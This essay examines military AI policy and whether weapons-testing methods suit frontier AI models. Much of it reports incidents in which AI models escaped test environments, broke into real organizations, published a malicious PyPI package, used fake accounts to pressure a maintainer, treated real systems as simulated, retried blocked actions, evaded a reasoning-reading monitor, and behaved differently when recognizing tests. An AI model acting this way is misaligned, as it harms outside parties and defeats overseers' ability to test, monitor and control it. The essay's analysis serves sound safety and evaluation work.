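A law binds the secretary too, but how tightly depends on its wording. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" could have as little effect as Hawley says the 1987 law on missile defenses had. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, who sees Kelly's measure as a response to fears that autonomous weapons might kill civilians with no clear human decision-maker in the chain. Naming a responsible officer would fix that, but it would not ensure that the officer could have prevented the deaths.

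A law can also be changed. The Senate Armed Services Committee calls this year's bill the 66th annual one, so Congress has a regular chance to correct its rules, though the stalled vote shows that the chance can come late. Congress could sensibly write into law the duties that do not depend on a definition of autonomy, such as reporting near misses and having someone independent judge the tests. The Pentagon could keep revising the definitions each year and explain the changes to Congress.

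### Putting human judgment to the test

NOTUS notes that the Senate bill does not explain what appropriate human judgment would look like. Testers therefore have no standard to apply, but they could still measure much of what matters. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not guarantee control, because AI shortens the time a person has to intervene. The reported 1,000 attacks on Iran in a day average one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once and people may have studied some targets for weeks, so the time spent on each decision cannot be worked out from this average. Testers should record how long each decision took and what information the person had.

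Testers could also measure how often operators catch mistakes by adding wrong targets to a realistic exercise, without warning, and counting how many the operators refuse. If they refused all of 59 wrong targets, that would support a catch rate above 95 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The exercise would also need many correct targets, because a crew that refused every target would catch every mistake but fail in combat.

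When a munition chooses its own target, no one approves the individual strike, so testers would have to examine the commander's decision to launch. They could show commanders the search area, ask which objects the weapon would attack, and compare the answers with what it did. Commanders who often guessed wrong would not control the weapon in Scharre's sense, because they could not reliably predict its behavior, regardless of how the policy described their judgment.

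No such test would satisfy everyone. Better tests can settle disputes with people who fear accidents, but some critics object on moral grounds. Gillibrand told NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm", and many campaigners share that view. Someone who holds it would object to a machine choosing whom to kill even if it made fewer mistakes than any human crew.

### Does the review slow weapons down?

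The administration blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption. The senior review is an awkward example, since no weapon had triggered the full process by 2022, so it cannot have delayed one directly. It may have discouraged developers from proposing weapons, as Kahn suggested when she described leaders who mistook the review for a barrier. If so, a clear statement that the directive bans nothing might speed up adoption as much as abolishing the review.

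Review delays could become a problem now that cheap drones change quickly. In *Winning by the Rules* (2026), Wood and Hamilton treat it as a familiar lesson of Ukraine that battlefield technology outpaces militaries, and they discuss how to improve weapons reviews rather than avoid them. In a hypothetical example where each of the two approvals takes 60 days and the program stops in the meantime, the reviews would add less than 3 percent to the schedule of a weapon that takes 12 years to develop, but about a third to that of a drone that takes one year. A substantial change to the drone's software could start the process again.

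That would be a better reason to speed up the review of such drones, with a deadline for officials to decide, than to drop the review altogether. The directive already has a waiver for urgent needs, so a commander in an emergency does not have to wait.

Nobody outside the government knows how long a review takes, though it is easy to measure. If Congress required the Pentagon's annual reports on these weapons to include the dates each program applied and received an answer, the defense committees could see within a year or two whether the reviews or something else was delaying weapons.

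## Do military testing methods work for frontier AI models?

Testers can time operators' decisions, or plant wrong targets in an exercise, because they know what the operators should do. A frontier model has no fixed job, since the same model can draft a memo, translate an intercepted radio message or break into a computer network. The Pentagon already uses models of this kind.

The Pentagon's Task Force Lima looked for ways to evaluate frontier models for military use. It ended with the creation of an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, meant for "rapid user-centric experimentation". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) found few details of how the cell would test anything. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They also quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who warned that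 commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office nevertheless announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The military was using Claude when the war with Iran began, despite the dispute over Anthropic's limits on its use.

### What CNAS has written about the link

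CNAS authors have only loosely connected weapons testing to frontier models. In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous systems lack the common sense to step outside their instructions. He added in a footnote that a future artificial general intelligence might adapt to new situations but would bring "other potentially more serious challenges", and referred readers to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for those.

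Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, an article for the website Lawfare, argued that assurance methods from one field can be used in another. Neural networks share a basic structure whether they read medical scans or intelligence reports, so a technique for testing one may work on another. They also thought rival states could share such techniques without revealing what makes their systems perform well. Their argument does not extend to test results. A military tester may learn how to search for worst cases from a hospital's tests on X-rays, but those tests provide no evidence about how a model will perform on satellite images.

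The two authors thought the main difficulty was turning a broad goal into precise rules that a tester can check, which engineers call the specification problem. For example, nobody has a rigorous mathematical definition of fairness or of compliance with international law. Language models add another difficulty, because users have found strings of apparent gibberish that get past a model's safeguards.

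The CNAS project on AI safety and stability covers both catastrophic AI failures and Pentagon testing, but a common project and funder do not mean that the work rests on a single theory. *Off Target*, the 2026 CNAS paper on alignment for military buyers and testers, connects the two subjects more closely.

Some military testing methods suit frontier models better than others. Weapons testing relies on a defined use, a measured failure rate, an independent tester, monitoring after deployment, and a way to shut the system down. Each has some equivalent for a frontier model.

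### A defined use

A weapon's requirements describe what it should do, against which targets and in what conditions, so testers have a defined set of cases to sample. For an air defense missile, they can list the likely speeds, altitudes, weather and jamming, and choose trials to cover them.

For a frontier model, the nearest equivalent is a description of one application. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. They therefore reject general benchmarks, sets of puzzles and other generic tasks, as evidence that a model is fit for command and control or for finding targets.

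Military testing methods work well when the Pentagon tests a specific application rather than the whole model. Suppose an office uses a model only to translate intercepted Arabic messages. Testers can collect messages in the right dialects and with realistic static, have linguists translate them, and count the model's serious errors. Such a test matters because language models perform poorly in Arabic, according to evidence cited by Khlaaf and Myers West, who also report that Israeli forces have used them on intercepted communications that help identify targets in Gaza.

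Testing on a sample of missions works badly when a model acts as an agent with a broad instruction and access to a computer. The user may ask for anything, and the model may take steps that nobody listed. Testers then have no defined set of missions to sample fairly, so a low failure rate on the tasks they chose may not hold for the tasks users bring.

### A measured failure rate

Testers can count a weapon's wrong engagements and calculate how many trials without one would support a required limit on such errors. They can similarly count the test runs in which a model does something harmful. Testing a model is also much cheaper than testing a munition, which is destroyed in the trial.

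The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, recorded such a rate in July 2026. Its testers asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, 9 in 43 is consistent with a true rate between roughly 10 and 36 percent. But that rate is for one model, one kind of hacking challenge and one set of instructions, so it can't be used to predict how often the same model would misbehave while summarizing reports.

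The harmful actions were also a different kind of failure from a broken part or a mistaken identification. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that this caused no real-world harm. The model was still working on the task its testers had set, but it used methods they did not want.

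A tester who scores only the result would count a run like that as a success if the model found the data. The score also has to cover how the model got the result, and a capable model can use methods the tester never considered. The failure may appear only when the permitted route is blocked, so a test in which every task has a fair solution can miss it.

### Break-ins from a test range

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

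All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer on a mock network and find a hidden piece of data. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had a live connection. In seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours, the models got into real systems belonging to outsiders.

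Anthropic was most concerned about a run with Mythos 5. The model found instructions that told the staff of a fictional company to install a software package that did not exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers get their software. It needed an email address to register an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to buy a phone number, then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems installed the package in less than an hour, before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials leaked from that system to get into the company's database.

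The brittle weapon Scharre describes fails because it cannot depart from its instructions, whereas Mythos 5 caused harm by improvising around every obstacle, including those that should have stopped it.

Militaries know how to prevent the open connection. For a missile test, range staff clear the area, track the missile and keep a way to destroy it, however much they trust its guidance. The X-62A's AI pilots flew with a safety pilot on board and fixed limits on height and distance. A cyber range needs equivalent safeguards. Its staff should check every path to the internet before the first run and end any run that contacts an outside address. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the paths and watching the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January, and the company found it in August.

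In Scharre's terms, these runs had a high damage potential, because a model could act for more than a day before anyone corrected it. Wallin later advised relaxing test safety rules for vehicles without crews, but that advice assumes an empty range, and a machine with an internet connection isn't confined to one. AISI had deliberately given its models internet access, as was its standard practice, but has since stopped. It now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

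### What the models did with the opening

A closed network would have prevented the break-ins, but the models' willingness to attack real systems would have gone undetected. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it revised that view, concluding that the models' reasoning was biased toward treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and that they pursued their task recklessly.

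Part of the evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restarted a model partway through a recorded run, changed the information in front of it, and counted what it did next. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. The table gives the percentage of replays in which it acted against the company again.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, bypassed logins or scanned |
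|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9 | 20.8 |
| A registration record for a long-established business | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 20.8 | 2.1 |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0 | 0 |

Opus 4.7 changed its behavior substantially when given evidence that it lacked permission, but not when given evidence that the target was real. None of the original instructions listed the permitted targets. Such a list would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, but the evidence on Mythos 5 is less reassuring. When researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model more often acknowledged possible harm and kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

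Military accident investigation methods offer limited help with frontier AI models. If a weapon's seeker locks on to the wrong object, engineers can replay its sensor data to see what it detected. Anthropic's investigators had the models' written reasoning, but at first they misread it, taking repeated references to a simulation as proof of what the models believed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a simulation of AISI's exercise. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A tester therefore cannot tell innocent mistakes from reckless ones by reading the model's explanation, and the two need different remedies.

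### Models that recognize a test

The calculation behind 299 failure-free trials depends on the trials being a sample of real use. This holds for a missile, which flies the same way whether or not it is being tested, but a language model may be able to tell tests from real use and behave differently.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well with one could do little better than chance with another.

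The main measure is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would produce 0.5, and perfect recognition would produce 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

All the models tended to rate records written by Claude as more like real use, regardless of who built the model doing the rating. The identity of the model that wrote a record accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in these scores, and the researchers had to correct for this bias. More importantly, they measured whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted and acts on the answer.

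Other research suggests that models can act on the belief that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. The experimenters saw more covert behavior when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, including whether it was in a test, and less when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. A model may therefore behave better in ordinary tests than in use.

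Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 of every 100 real tasks but always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 999 tests in 1,000. It would have an 86 percent chance of completing 2,995 test trials without a failure. That result would normally rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, yet the model's failure rate on real tasks would be 50 times as high. More trials of the same kind would hardly help, because a safe model and one that is very good at recognizing tests could both complete a long series without a failure.

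Today's models probably do not recognize tests that reliably. If this model recognized only 80 percent of them, the same 2,995 trials would produce about 30 failures. The testers would know that something was wrong but would estimate the failure rate at 1 in 100 when it was actually 5 in 100.

The bias can also run the other way, when a model behaves worse because it concludes that nothing around it is real. Anthropic rebuilt its exercise as a simulation in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run that reviewers checked, the model correctly treated some part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. Anthropic also warns that its automated tester tries to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are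 probably higher than a fixed test would produce.

The newer models did better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. This advice is sensible because Mythos 5 had also described the real systems it attacked as simulated.

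The method of Li and colleagues also shows which tests are easiest for models to recognize, so testers can replace those or give them less weight. They can also build new tests from records of real work. These steps can reduce the problem, but they would not restore the assumption that weapons testers take for granted.

### An independent tester

The Pentagon's operational test office is independent of the programs whose weapons it tests, and it reports to Congress. The nearest equivalents for frontier models are AISI and private evaluators such as METR. They have the expertise but depend largely on developers for access to the models.

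METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a weapons test would not be considered independent if the Army could stop its publication. METR expects later work to be on different terms.

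Outsiders have had more freedom to investigate after things went wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned message board. For its four incidents, Anthropic agreed to let METR see records from outside the period in question and let employees share confidential information.

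Developers can also decide not to involve a tester. Anthropic bypassed the UK AI Security Institute for the first time when it released Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Some lawmakers want to remove that choice. Illinois has enacted the first law requiring annual outside audits of large AI models, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank.

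Mythos 5's training shows why an outside tester might help. Anthropic trained one version with early exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible and stopping, and another without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic's employees found it much more usable, and the company released it as Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, a wider set of them reduced biased reasoning.

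An independent tester with the same results might also have accepted the version that scored worse, because the measured difference was small. But a tester with no product to ship might have asked for more runs first. The Pentagon could require such testing for models it buys, if its test office had the staff.

### Monitoring after fielding

The directive on autonomous weapons requires the military to watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings, data or use. A frontier model is easier to monitor than a munition, which usually destroys its own records when it hits. A company that runs a model on its own computers can record everything the model writes and does.

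After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, most from testing and training. No army could examine its weapons' past behavior on that scale. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

A recorded event can still go unnoticed. Anthropic replayed its incidents to see whether its existing safeguards would have caught them. One was an AI monitor that reads records afterwards and looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. The company's newer monitors, which watch for attempts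 to leave the test environment and block them at once, caught the attacks reliably. However, Anthropic built those monitors after the incidents, so this result is weaker evidence that they would catch new attacks.

Some problems appear only in use. An earlier Anthropic model showed its most concerning behavior only after the company had begun using it internally, under monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, uses this case in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* to argue that testing before release is still necessary, but that control should rest mainly on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorization. Repeated authorization resembles the directive's rule that a substantially changed weapon needs a new review, except that a model's users can change what it does simply by giving it a new task.

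Incident reports also help other developers. Wallin and Reddie had proposed an AI incident reporting system modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's system for nuclear emergencies, which has users in more than 150 countries. The events of July 2026 support their proposal. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and identified its first three incidents the next day. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

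Military use could remove much of this advantage. If the Pentagon runs a model on a classified network, the developer may not see the records, and other companies may never hear of an incident. The Pentagon would then need its own people to monitor the model and a way to warn others without revealing the operation.

### A way to shut the system down

An operator can put a Patriot launcher on standby, and a test pilot can switch off the AI and take the controls. Similarly, a model's user can end a session, and safeguards can block individual actions. A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it from every user at once, which is more control than an army has over missiles it has already handed out.

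The abort switch has to work, though. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving the target a network address that another machine already used. This made the exercise impossible, so the model tried to abort it, but the command failed because of a configuration error in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into a third party's computer. Drone testers would check the abort command before the first flight.

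A blocked model may try another way. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with a safeguard that denies dangerous actions, the model often attempted slightly different versions of the denied actions. The changes were simple and the safeguard caught them, so Anthropic expects that the safeguard would have worked. A more capable model might try harder. Ending a run also does not undo its effects. Switching off Mythos 5 after it had published its package would not have removed the package from PyPI or from the systems that had installed it. Developers cannot recall downloaded copies of a model they have released publicly.

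Policymakers also disagree about who should control the switch. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act. According to the news site Forkast, Lieu argued in August that AISI's findings made it more urgent to pass the bill this year. By contrast, the White House memorandum of June 2026 denies companies any such switch over AI that troops depend on. If the developer loses the switch, the Pentagon needs its own, and officers who understand the model well enough to know when to use it.

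### Should military models meet the old safety thresholds?

Khlaaf and Myers West think the AI industry has avoided the question of how safe is safe enough. They cite Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who became a pioneer of risk analysis. Starr thought technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and let society's decision-makers judge which are acceptable. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered equal to the normal risks of daily life.

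Engineers express some of these limits as *safety integrity levels*, which set how often a safeguard may fail when a system needs it. At level 1 it may fail between 1 and 10 percent of the time, and at level 4, the strictest, no more than 0.01 percent. A tester would need nearly 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of level 4.

The authors argue that general-purpose models in defense should meet established thresholds like any other safety-critical system. They accuse AI companies of using the terms of safety engineering without its substance. Traditionally, a *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. They write that companies such as Google DeepMind have applied the term to general models and to unquantified claims, such as that a model will not cause a large catastrophe. They also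 reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in ways that people do not.

In practice, nobody can yet measure whether a general model meets such a threshold. Anthropic says that building alignment tests that represent a model's behavior in real use is an open research problem, though it was explaining its own incidents, not answering Khlaaf and Myers West. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for misalignment as "still nascent". A limit of 1 failure in 10,000 is of little use unless testers can define the 10,000 cases and be sure that the model treats them as real.

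This is a good reason to fund research, but not to waive the threshold. If nobody can show that a model is reliable enough to choose targets, a safety engineer would conclude it should not choose them yet. A developer who wants an exception should have to explain why the military need outweighs an unknown risk.

Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they set alignment aside. They regard fears that a model might inflict harm on its own initiative as speculative, and argue that safety engineering deals with hazards, not with what a system intends. A year later, models broke into real companies while pursuing the tasks their testers had set. An ordinary hazard analysis might well have found the open connection, but predicting what the models would do with it would have required alignment research.

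The Pentagon can still apply the thresholds to the safeguards around a model. Suppose a model proposes targets and 1 proposal in 100 is wrong. If an operator checks every proposal against independent information and catches 95 percent of the errors, 1 proposal in 2,000 will lead to a wrong attack. The operator's 5 percent failure rate is level 1. To support a level 2 claim, operators would have to reject 299 planted wrong targets without missing one. Testers could run that exercise now, even though they cannot measure how the model behaves in general.

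The arithmetic assumes that the operator's errors are independent of the model's. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system too readily, and a language model can also give operators a persuasive reason for each choice. Anthropic's monitor caught far more when it could not read the model's reasoning. Testers should run the exercise with and without the model's explanations to see whether operators catch fewer wrong targets when they can read them.
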